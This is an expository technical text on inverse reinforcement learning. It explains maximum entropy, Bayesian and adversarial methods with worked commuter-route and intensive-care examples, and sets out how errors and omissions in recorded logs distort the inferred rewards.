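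In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted a method that could use data such as their GPS records of taxi drivers, which they describe as inherently noisy and imperfect. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching can cope with imperfect behaviour, but many different mixtures of policies match the same feature averages, and their method has no principle for choosing among them.

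Ziebart and colleagues also require the model to match the expert's average feature totals. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that do so, they take the one with the largest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The resulting model has no preference between routes beyond what the averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, it takes the form

P(trajectory) = exp(reward of the trajectory) / Z

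where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times more likely.

With two routes, Z cancels from the ratio of the probabilities. If the driver takes the first route with probability p, then

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

For an 80/20 split, the gap is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In the river example, 5w − 4 = 1.39, so w ≈ 1.08. A 99/1 split would give a gap of 4.60 and a w of 1.72. The zero reward no longer fits either driver, since it predicts that they use the two roads equally often.

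For a whole road network, the weights have no such direct formula, and the method finds them by gradient ascent on the likelihood of the recorded trips. The gradient is simple:

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts are the averages in the log, and the expected counts are the averages the model predicts with its current weights. The commuter covers 0.8 × 5 = 4 riverside kilometres on an average morning. With w = 0, the model gives the river road a probability of 1.8% and predicts 0.09 km, so the gradient is 4 − 0.09 = 3.91 and w should rise. With w = 1, the prediction is 3.66 km and the gradient falls to 0.34. The gradient is zero at w ≈ 1.08, where the model's averages match the commuter's and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore applies.

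Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts without listing every route through a city, which would take far too long. They work backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from each road segment. The probability of each turn is its share of this sum. They then work forwards from the start, using these probabilities to calculate the expected number of times each segment is used.

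The value of 1.08 assumes a cost of 1 per minute. If the cost per minute, c, is also unknown, the log provides only one equation, 5w − 4c = 1.39, for two unknowns. On the logged trips, a driver with c = 1 and w = 1.08 behaves exactly like one with c = 2 and w = 1.88. However, the first would accept about 1.08 extra minutes for a riverside kilometre and the second only 0.94. Separating them requires trips with a different trade-off between minutes and kilometres.

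Ziebart and colleagues' original formula is only an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, models the demonstrator as maximising expected reward plus a bonus for the entropy of the action choices at each step. It is causal because each choice depends only on what has happened so far, not on later chance events.

### Bayesian inference and the Boltzmann model

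Maximum entropy IRL returns one set of weights, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian IRL* (2007) returns a probability for every candidate reward, which shows how much uncertainty about the reward remains after seeing the log. It requires a prior p(R), which is how plausible each reward was before seeing the log, and a likelihood, which is how probable the log is under each reward.

The usual likelihood comes from *Boltzmann rationality*. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The demonstrator chooses a with probability

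P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The parameter β measures reliability. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks actions at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the common assumption that the choices are independent once the Q\*-values are fixed, so the likelihood of a log D is the product of these probabilities over all its recorded actions. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

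p(R | D) = p(D | R) × p(R) / p(D)

Suppose the commuter's riverside weight w is 0.8, 1 or 2, that all three are equally plausible in advance, and that β = 1. The model predicts the river road on 50%, 73% and 99.8% of mornings respectively. If a log of five mornings contains four river trips and one by the main road, the posterior probabilities are 28% for w = 0.8, 70% for w = 1 and 2% for w = 2. If all five trips had followed the river, the probabilities would have been 3%, 17% and 80%. The single main-road trip nearly eliminates w = 2 because a driver with that weight would take the main road only about once in 400 mornings.

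A posterior is useful for planning as well as for reporting uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trains an apprentice to maximise either the average result over the posterior or a more cautious criterion that concentrates on the bad cases. It also uses the posterior to choose a starting state that should make the expert's next demonstration as informative as possible. Someone working from an old log cannot ask for another demonstration, but can still use the posterior to see which preferences remain uncertain.

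The Boltzmann model assigns probabilities to actions one at a time, whereas maximum entropy IRL assigns them to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. Two share their first stretch of road, and the third is separate from the start. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model splits the probability equally between the two options at the first junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

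Inferring a reward reverses this calculation. If drivers use the three routes equally often, an analyst using maximum entropy IRL concludes that the routes are equally good, while one who assumes the Boltzmann model with β = 1 concludes that the separate route is worse by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both analysts use the same log, which contains no errors, so the difference comes from their models. Ziebart and colleagues regard the Boltzmann model's behaviour here as a defect, and their objection is convincing for choices between complete routes. It is less obvious whether the objection holds for a driver who decides at each junction.

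### Adversarial methods

Computing Z or Q\* requires repeated planning, which takes a lot of computation for robots and other systems with continuous states. Adversarial methods instead train two neural networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one network learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the learner's policy is trained to make them harder to distinguish. This matches the expert's occupancy measure, but once training succeeds, the first network can no longer distinguish the pairs, so its output carries little information about the reward. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the first network from a reward term and a potential-shaping term to separate the reward from the shaping. This separation is guaranteed only under restrictive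 conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state. Like maximum entropy IRL, both methods require running policies in the environment or a simulator.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse and colleagues ask what an analyst could learn about the reward from unlimited data if the demonstrator followed the assumed model exactly. If the demonstrator is optimal, the analyst can narrow the reward only to the feasible set, which still contains both w = 1 and w = 8. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, or follows the maximum causal entropy model, the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. An analyst who sees trajectories rather than the policy itself also cannot learn the rewards of transitions the demonstrator could never reach.

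Shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of policies, so every remaining reward would lead to the same optimal policy in the same environment. The noisy demonstrator therefore reveals more than the perfect one. A driver who occasionally takes the main road reveals how strongly they prefer the river, which can't be learned from a perfect driver who never takes the main road.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why observed behaviour cannot reveal whether a reward has been shaped. In these models, action probabilities depend only on the differences between the values of the actions available in a state, so adding the same amount to all those values leaves the behaviour unchanged.

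The extra information depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise. In the Boltzmann model, the expert makes worse mistakes less often, so the analyst can infer the strength of a preference from the error rate. A driver who takes the wrong road on 20% of mornings out of habit, no matter how much worse it is, would produce the same 80/20 split, but the analyst could learn from that driver's log only that the river road is better.

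Even when the form is right, β is usually unknown. The formula contains only the product of β and the rewards, so an 80/20 split shows that β times the reward gap is 1.39. The gap could be 1.39 for a driver with β = 1, or 13.9 for a less reliable driver with β = 0.1. Fixing β at 1 sets the unit in which rewards are measured, which does no harm when comparing one driver's preferences with each other. Comparing two drivers is riskier, because the one who seems to have weaker preferences may just choose less reliably.

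Economists have a different explanation for the same formula. In *dynamic discrete choice* models, people always choose the best option, but their reward for each option includes a random part that the observer cannot see. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues take this view when they assume that drivers are optimal and only seem random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the random part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the model makes exactly the same predictions as maximum causal entropy. An observer with only a log of states and actions therefore cannot tell which explanation is right for the commuter's main-road mornings, however many trips the log contains.

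### Picking one reward from the set

A planner usually needs a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort approaches by how they deal with the other feasible rewards. Some methods take any reward that fits and plan as if it were the true one, which works well if the choice is lucky. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case result over all feasible rewards, which can be overly cautious and is hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over the feasible rewards, weighted by a prior.

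The obvious prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are observed. Suppose a left turn leads to a junction with ten onward roads and a right turn leads to one. If all the roads have random rewards, the best of the ten will usually have a higher reward than the single road, so under this prior, drivers will probably turn left.

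Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values that a reward produces, with the limits set so that every policy the model allows has an equal share of the rewards. They then take the *centroid*, or average, of the feasible rewards within those limits. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so planning with the average reward also minimises the average loss. After rescaling, the centroids have simple formulas, where π_E(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s:

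| Behavioural model | Representative reward for action a in state s | River road / main road, 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes a, 0 if not (visited states only) | does not apply to a split |
| Maximum causal entropy | ln π_E(a\|s) | −0.22 / −1.61 |
| Boltzmann | ln(π_E(a\|s) / the largest such probability in s) | 0 / −1.39 |

Both noisy models reproduce the gap of 1.39. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the behavioural model is correct, planning with any of the three in the original environment gives an optimal policy under the true reward.

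The centroid is less informative in a new environment. All three formulas reward the expert's habitual action in each state, whatever that action achieves, so they return a transformed copy of the policy rather than the purpose behind the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a 10 by 10 grid and then reversed the direction in which each arrow action moves the agent. The planned policies tried to repeat the expert's actions in the same cells, although these now moved the agent the other way. In the button example, a policy planned with the centroid would keep pressing the button. The centroid is still a defensible choice for someone who has no further information, and Lazzati and Metelli state explicitly that their prior is a mathematical device, not a claim about which rewards experts really have.

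The centroids are easy to estimate. For an optimal expert, the log only has to include every state on the expert's routes. If there are 200 such states and the rarest occurs on 1% of trips, about 830 trips are enough with 95% probability. The noisy models require more data, because the analyst must also estimate how often the expert takes each action. Rare actions are a particular problem. If all the recorded trips follow the river, the two-route formula gives an infinite gap. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by replacing very low frequencies with a small positive minimum, and Ziebart and colleagues use a training method that tends to keep the weights small. With either safeguard, the size of the inferred preference depends partly on the safeguard itself.

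### How fast the estimate improves

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that in maximum causal entropy IRL, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. It also proves that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors, when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct. Four times as many trips therefore halve the typical error. After 100 mornings, the commuter's estimated gap of 1.39 has a standard error of 0.25, which corresponds to 0.05 in w. After 400 mornings, both standard errors are half as large.

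The result measures an error in the weights by how much it changes the predicted behaviour. Some errors, such as a change from c = 1 and w = 1.08 to c = 2 and w = 1.88, do not affect the predicted behaviour at all, and more trips between the same two roads will never reduce them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem assumes that every change in the weights affects behaviour. Where this assumption fails, the analysis still applies to the combinations of weights that do affect behaviour.

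The theorem also covers demonstrators who do not fit the model. In that case, the estimate converges at the same 1/n rate to the weights that come closest to reproducing their behaviour. The bound on the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the learned ones then includes a part that shrinks with more data and a fixed part, equal to the mismatch that remains even with the best weights in the model.

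### Which mistakes the randomness absorbs

Ziebart and colleagues present maximum entropy IRL as a principled way to deal with noisy and imperfect behaviour, and for some kinds of noise it is. It can handle a driver who occasionally takes a worse route, whereas a method that assumed an optimal driver would fail. Slips that are equally likely in either direction have a limited effect on the inferred preference. Suppose a commuter's real preferences would produce an 80/20 split in favour of the river road, but on one morning in ten the commuter is distracted and takes either road at random. The log then shows 77% river trips, and the inferred gap falls from 1.39 to 1.21. The method slightly underestimates the preference for the river road but still gets its direction right.

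Slips in only one direction have a different effect. Suppose a tree hides the sign for the river road, and the driver misses the turn on a quarter of the mornings when they mean to take it. They never take the river road by accident, so no opposite errors offset these. The river road's share falls from 80% to 60%, the gap falls to 0.41 and w falls to 0.88. If the driver missed half of the turns, the share would be 40% and the analyst would infer a preference for the main road.

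The gradient in maximum entropy IRL depends on the log only through its average feature counts. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces those averages, so any error that shifts the averages also shifts the weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* makes a similar point about information missing from the recorded state, which can cause a driver's beliefs or constraints to be learned as tastes. A log that systematically places cars on the wrong road has the same effect as the hidden sign.

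A longer log makes this harder to notice. With 10,000 mornings and the sign still hidden, the analyst would report a gap of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.02, although the gap that matches the driver's intentions is 1.39.

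## How errors in a log reach the inferred reward

The driver who cannot see the sign for the river road takes the main road, so the log of those mornings is accurate. An analyst can shift the same averages even when the driver makes no mistake. A raw log contains no states, actions or trajectories, so the analyst has to construct them from GPS points or chart entries. Each choice in constructing them can change the reward that IRL infers.

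### From GPS points to taxi trips

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, at all times of day. The cabs covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. Their MDP for the roads around the city has over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves between segments as actions. They learned one set of weights for all the drivers and did not rank them by skill.

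The GPS points were sparse, so the researchers used a *particle filter* to place them on the road network. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the car's position, moves each one forward using an assumed model of motion, and favours those that agree with the next GPS point. When the points are too sparse to show which road the car is on, the filter relies more on the assumed motion. If the analyst assumes that cars keep to the faster road, the filter will tend to place them there, and IRL would then partly recover the analyst's own assumption.

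On a road network, the matched segments also show the driver's actions, because the next segment shows which turn the driver took. Inferring actions from the resulting positions is unreliable when actions have uncertain outcomes. For example, a robot that ends up one cell to the east may have tried to go north and slipped.

Next, Ziebart and colleagues split the driving into about 13,000 trips, using a time threshold to identify stops. The splits matter because the model uses the end of each trip as the driver's goal and scores every earlier turn by how well it serves that goal. If the threshold is too long, a quick drop-off is missed and two fares become one trip with an odd detour. If it is too short, a traffic jam ends the trip and the driver seems to have been heading for the middle of a road. The researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips for having fewer than ten segments, too many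 loops or too much noise. Discarding trips with too many loops probably removed many that were wrongly joined, along with some in which the driver circled for a good reason.

The model represented each route by 22 numbers: the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and lane count, and the number of turns of each kind. These numbers did not include time of day or weather, so a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour looks inconsistent. The model also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The total penalty depends on how the map divides the roads, so a street adds 14 seconds if the map splits it into ten segments but only 1.4 if it is a single segment.

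The researchers trained on 20% of the remaining trips, or about 1,850, and tested on the other 7,403. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination. One competing method, *maximum margin planning*, looks for weights under which the recorded behaviour scores higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from the recorded behaviour.

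| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted | Average log probability of a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% | not available |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | not available |
| Boltzmann model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann model, cheapest route under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | not available |
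| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy IRL did best on every measure. Its log probability was 1.06 higher than the Boltzmann model's, so it typically assigned the driver's route about 2.9 times the probability. Still, the fastest route alone accounts for 72% of the distance, so the learned preferences add only about six percentage points.

The test trips went through the same particle filter, threshold and exclusions as the training trips. If this processing regularly put cabs on the wrong one of two parallel roads, it did so in both sets, and a model that learned the error would score better for it. This may matter little for prediction. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination, and a model can do this usefully without correctly inferring the driver's reasons. But planning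 for changed roads requires a reward that does not depend on such errors.

### Time steps and gaps

Using hospital records requires similar decisions. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the treatment of low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They kept adults aged 18 to 80 who stayed at least 24 hours and had a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or below, which left 1,684 stays. They divided each stay into one-hour steps. The state consisted of 14 clinical variables and the time step, and the action was no treatment, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a dose of intravenous fluid, or both a vasopressor and fluid. This gave about 100,000 transitions, or roughly 60 per stay.

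These actions omit the size of a dose and the order of treatments within the hour. A clinician who gives fluid, sees no response and starts a vasopressor 40 minutes later is recorded as taking the same action as one who starts both at once. Shorter steps would preserve the order, but they would create many more steps in which nobody made a decision, and each of these would count as a choice not to treat.

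Logs also have gaps, for instance where a phone loses its signal. Mai, Low and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data*, compared three ways of handling gaps, using 1,832 complete taxi trips on a network of 7,288 road links. They deleted one continuous stretch from each trip at random and varied its expected length. The first method trained only on the connected pieces. The second listed possible paths across each gap, up to a depth of five or eight links, and weighted them by their probability under the current model. The third, their own, solved systems of linear equations to calculate the total probability of crossing the gap by any path. They scored each method by how probable the complete trips were under its inferred reward.

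When each link had less than a 40% chance of being missing, the methods performed almost equally well. As the chance rose to 90%, the exact calculation was clearly the best. Listing paths did worse than ignoring the gaps, because a list of short paths represents a long gap poorly.

These results apply to gaps that fall at random, but real gaps often depend on the route. Phones lose their signal in tunnels, so for the commuter who takes the bridge four mornings out of five and the tunnel on the fifth, training only on the connected pieces would remove the tunnel from the data and make the bridge look like the only crossing the commuter uses.

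### An error that more trips do not remove

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee adds up two errors, one from the algorithm and one from sampling. An analyst can make both small because the proof assumes the recorded trajectories are genuine samples of the expert's behaviour.

Suppose instead that, as the number of trips grows, the averages in the log approach some other point, μ_L. The bound then has a third term:

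‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ̂‖ + ‖μ̂ − μ_L‖ + ‖μ_L − μ_E‖

where μ̂ is the average over the trips in the log. The distance from μ(π) to μ̂ is the algorithm's error, and more iterations reduce it. The distance from μ̂ to μ_L is sampling error, and more trips reduce it. The distance from μ_L to μ_E is *bias*, which neither of them affects.

In the highway example, the expert spends 0.6 of the time in the right lane and 0.1 close to other cars. Suppose the car's sensor wrongly counts vehicles in neighbouring lanes as close, so the log records 0.3 instead of 0.1. A learner that matches this log perfectly will spend 0.6 of its time in the right lane and 0.3 close to other cars. If the true reward weights are 0.5 for the right lane and −0.5 for closeness, the expert scores 0.25 and the learner 0.15. Logging more trips does not change this loss of 0.10. The loss would be 0.2 if the expert cared only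 about avoiding other cars, and zero if the expert cared only about the right lane.

Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For two features measured as shares, the sampling error is, with 95% probability, at most about 0.21 after 100 trips and 0.02 after 10,000, while the bias stays at 0.2. After about the first hundred trips, the analyst would therefore gain more from checking the sensor than from collecting more data.

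Bias is sometimes visible in the results. Abbeel and Ng mention that the estimated feature expectations may be ones that no policy can achieve. The algorithm then cannot match them, and a remaining distance much larger than the sampling error suggests a problem with the log or the model of the environment. But a policy can easily achieve shares of (0.6, 0.3) by driving badly, so in this example the algorithm would converge without any sign of the bias.

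Random errors in the raw data can also produce bias. If GPS noise causes 10% of the cars on each of two parallel roads to be logged on the other, the busier road loses more cars than it gains, and a true 80/20 split becomes 74/26 in the log. Position errors that average to zero can therefore still bias the recorded route choices, so an analyst has to check whether the errors average out in the features.

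### How mismatched trips reverse a preference

One-sided matching errors can reverse a preference, as the hidden sign did when the driver missed half of the turns. Suppose drivers take route A on 40% of trips and route B on 60%. The two routes run close together for part of the way, and the matching software favours A because it is the larger road. If the software assigns 30% of the B trips to A, the share of A in the log is

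0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58

The true reward gap between A and B is ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ −0.41, so drivers prefer B. The inferred gap is ln(0.58/0.42) ≈ +0.32. A route planner using the inferred reward would send people along A, which most drivers avoid.

The reversal happens whenever the software misassigns more than one B trip in six, so an error rate well below 30% is enough. With a true split of 48/52, misassigning more than one in 26 would reverse the preference. Errors in both directions are less dangerous. They weaken a preference, as the distracted commuter's slips do, but they cannot reverse a preference between two routes if the two error rates are equal and below 50%.

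An analyst cannot detect the labelling errors from the log alone. If the log shows drivers taking A on 58% of trips, the true share could be 58% with no errors, 40% with 30% of B trips mislabelled as A, or 16% with 50% of B trips mislabelled. The analyst needs separate evidence about the error rate, such as dashcam footage from a sample of trips. If the footage shows that 30% of B trips are mislabelled, the corrected share is (0.58 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.40.

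### Poor averages from good demonstrations

A small number of recordings can give badly wrong feature averages, even if the recordings are accurate. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010) tested how much this affects maximum margin planning and the linear programming method of Syed, Bowling and Schapire. They used grids where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and the reward depends on the region. The expert was optimal, and each method received ten trajectories of 50 steps.

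On a 16 by 16 grid with 64 regions, the expert earned an average reward of 0.528 per step. Given ten expert trajectories, maximum margin planning earned 0.000 and linear programming 0.026. A much simpler method, which copied the expert's most common action in the nearest visited states, earned 0.520. The trajectories therefore contained enough information to act well on this grid, but the first two methods lost it by reducing the trajectories to averages.

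Boularias and Chaib-Draa blame the averages because ten trajectories reach only some of the states, the averages ignore the known transition probabilities, and the methods compare totals from trajectories that stop with totals for a policy that runs forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, the first 50 steps carry only about 39% of the total weight, and more 50-step trajectories would not supply the rest. To keep the truncation error within ε, Abbeel and Ng's rule would require about 229 steps when ε(1 − γ) = 0.1. Where an analyst cuts a log into episodes therefore affects the bias as well as the goals.

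To fix this, Boularias and Chaib-Draa complete the expert's policy before calculating the averages. The completed policy takes the expert's recorded action in visited states and the best action under the current guess of the reward in all others. They then use the known transition probabilities to calculate the policy's exact feature expectations. With this change, maximum margin planning earned 0.525, almost as much as the expert, and linear programming earned 0.435.

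The remedy cannot supply information that the demonstrations lack. On a 24 by 24 grid with a separate feature for each of the 576 cells, the expert earned 0.310 and the improved maximum margin planning earned only 0.051, because the trajectories contained no evidence about the reward in cells the expert had not visited. The remedy also assumes that the expert is optimal, and it holds every recorded action fixed, so a wrongly matched turn in a reconstructed log would become a constraint on the completed policy.

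In a car-racing simulation, maximum margin planning worked well with simple averages when every demonstration began at the same point and a few trajectories covered most of the states the car could reach. With random starting points, it failed to learn a good policy from those averages.

Boularias and Chaib-Draa also prove that, in maximum margin planning, the error in the reward weights approaches zero as the error in the feature averages does. But the weights can change abruptly as the error shrinks. Without a penalty on their size, the method always returns a corner of a many-sided surface, and a slight change in the averages can move the solution to a different corner.

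### Two sources of error in the reward

Feature averages combine everything that can go wrong with a log. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, separate errors about what the expert does from errors about what actions lead to. They begin with a formula for every reward under which the expert is optimal:

r(s, a) = −A(s, a) × N(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

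N(s, a) is 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A(s, a) is how much worse that action is than the expert's own, and can be any non-negative number. V(s) is the value of the state and can be any function. The terms in V are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so they do not affect which policy is optimal.

An analyst with a log has only estimates of the expert's policy and the transition probabilities P. Putting these estimates into the formula, with the same A and V, gives a reward r̂ that fits the estimated problem. Subtracting one reward from the other leaves

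|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ A(s, a) × M(s, a) + γ |Σ (P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a))V(s′)|

M(s, a) is 1 if the analyst wrongly believes that the expert takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, A and V can be at most R_max/(1 − γ). In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) prove a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their version replaces M with the difference between the true and estimated probabilities of the action.

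The expert-policy term shows which recording errors distort the inferred reward most. Suppose a chart lists a drug that the patient never received. If the drug would have made little difference, A and the error in the reward are both small. A is large if the drug would have been dangerous, because the analyst must then find a reward under which giving it was the right decision.

The transition term applies even when the log of actions is perfect. Suppose roadworks close the main road for a month but the analyst's map shows it as open. The drivers' detours will then look like a dislike of the main road. Small errors in the probabilities can matter too. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, V can range from −10 to 10. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time but the analyst estimates 85%. In the worst case, where success leads to a state worth 10 and failure to one worth −10, or the reverse, the transition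 term has a magnitude of 0.9, close to the maximum reward of 1.

Metelli and colleagues were concerned with sampling error, but the inequality holds for any two policies and any two sets of transition probabilities, so it also covers bias. It guarantees only that some reward in the estimated feasible set is close to the true one, and an IRL method may choose another reward in that set. To guarantee the converse, that every reward in the estimated set is close to one that fits the true expert, the analyst has to identify every action the expert takes in each state, rather than just one per state, which was enough for the first guarantee.

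Lindner and colleagues point out that a reward error in a state that is hard to reach has little effect on the resulting policy's performance. In a new environment, the error matters if good policies there visit that state. For example, an error in the reward for a quiet back road may do no harm until a closure elsewhere sends traffic down it.

Both groups use their bounds to decide where to collect more data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also choose which environments the expert should demonstrate in, so that the reward transfers to new ones. An analyst with an old log can't choose what data to collect, but can use the inequality to decide which entries to check first: harmful actions that the expert seems to have taken, and transitions between states of very different value.

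### What the expert knew and the log omits

Benac and colleagues give an example of a log in which every entry is correct but the inferred reward is wrong. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include blood pressure. Standard IRL would therefore assign B the higher reward and count the doctors' choices as wrong a quarter of the time.

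Maximum entropy IRL would infer a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in favour of B. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone B and treats 75% of patients correctly. A policy that reproduces the doctors' proportions exactly, by giving A to a random quarter of patients, treats only 62.5% correctly.

The missing variable does more damage if it also affects how patients fare. This is called *hidden confounding*, where something outside the log influences both the action and its outcome. Suppose the survival rates in the example are as follows.

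| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low blood pressure (25%) | 70% | 40% |
| Patients with high blood pressure (75%) | 88% | 90% |
| Survival in the log | 70% | 90% |
| Survival if every patient received the treatment | 83.5% | 77.5% |

In the log, B appears to be better by 20 percentage points, because the doctors gave A only to the sicker patients. If everyone received the same treatment, A would be better by 6 points. An analyst who estimates the transition probabilities from this log gets them wrong for both treatments. IRL assumes that the doctors choose well, yet they use a treatment that seems to lower survival, so it may infer that they have some other motive, such as a preference for cheaper drugs.

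Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, show a similar distortion with a simulated walking robot. The right step size depends on a random factor that the demonstrator sees but the log omits. At the start of the hallway, the true value of being stable is 5.5, slightly more than the 5.0 for being unstable. Standard estimates from a competent demonstrator's log are 10 for both, because a demonstrator who always picks the right step loses nothing by being unstable. Estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's log are −42 for being stable and −23 for being unstable, which reverses the order. Li and colleagues note that with hidden confounding, the data generally cannot determine a policy's value at any sample size, so they calculate upper limits on the values instead.

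### Estimating how much is missing

When doctors' recorded actions look suboptimal, an analyst may conclude that the doctors sometimes err or that the dataset is incomplete, depending on whether the analyst trusts the dataset or the doctors. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded actions to look optimal.

Their method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, has two phases. It first fits an ordinary IRL model to the recorded data, with one reward for all trajectories. It then freezes this reward and gives each trajectory n its own adjustment:

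adjusted reward = shared reward(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) × zₙ(k, a)

Here x is the recorded part of the state. Each κ is a bell-shaped function centred on a point μₖ among the possible states, so an adjustment mostly affects states near that point. The number zₙ(k, a) is how much trajectory n raises or lowers the reward for action a near μₖ. Training penalises the size of these numbers and any change in what the model predicts when they are all zero, so improvements have to come from the adjustments. The average total size of the adjustments per trajectory measures how much information may be missing.

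Benac and colleagues first tested the method on problems where they knew what was missing. In three navigation tasks, the expert knew whether to turn left or right, but the log contained only the position. In a cancer simulator, they hid selected variables from the learner. They then applied the method to the low-blood-pressure data from MIMIC-IV, again hiding some of the variables. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of expert actions that the model predicts. For the navigation tasks, it covers only the places where the hidden information matters.

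| Data | What the learner sees or lacks | Accuracy, ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one left/right fact, used once | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one left/right fact, used twice | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two separate left/right facts | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | Sees all variables but one | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
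| Cancer simulator | Sees time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Sees time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Sees time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

As expected, the adjustments are larger when more information is hidden from the learner. One hidden fact leads to adjustments of about the same size whether the expert uses it once or twice, and two hidden facts lead to adjustments a little over twice as large. In the intensive-care data, adding variables that carry little information about treatment barely changes the size, while adding the rest reduces it by more than half. The adjustments also show where information is missing. When the learner in the cancer simulator saw only the time,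 ordinary IRL failed around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments were near those months.

The improvement in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the method fits each trajectory's adjustments to the same actions it is then scored on. With large enough adjustments, it could reproduce any sequence of actions. The sizes of the adjustments are also comparable only within one dataset, because they depend on settings such as the number of bell-shaped functions, which was 10 for the cancer simulator and 30 for intensive care.

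We also cannot tell from the size why the actions look inconsistent. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians in MIMIC-IV may have relied on bedside assessments or other facts about the patient that the database lacks. Disagreement among clinicians about treatment would also increase the size, because the method assumes that they are all close to optimal under one shared reward. Errors in the treatment records, such as a vasopressor infusion that a nurse started but forgot to chart, would increase it too.

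## Recovering the intended trajectory from flawed recordings

If an expert makes different mistakes on each attempt, combining several attempts can show the intended behaviour more accurately than any single attempt. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, used this to teach aerobatics to a radio-controlled helicopter. Their pilot could not fly a perfect flip, and specifying the exact path of one by hand is very hard. They therefore treated each recorded flight as noisy evidence of a hidden trajectory, the one the pilot intended, and estimated that trajectory from all the flights.

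### Why averaging the flights fails

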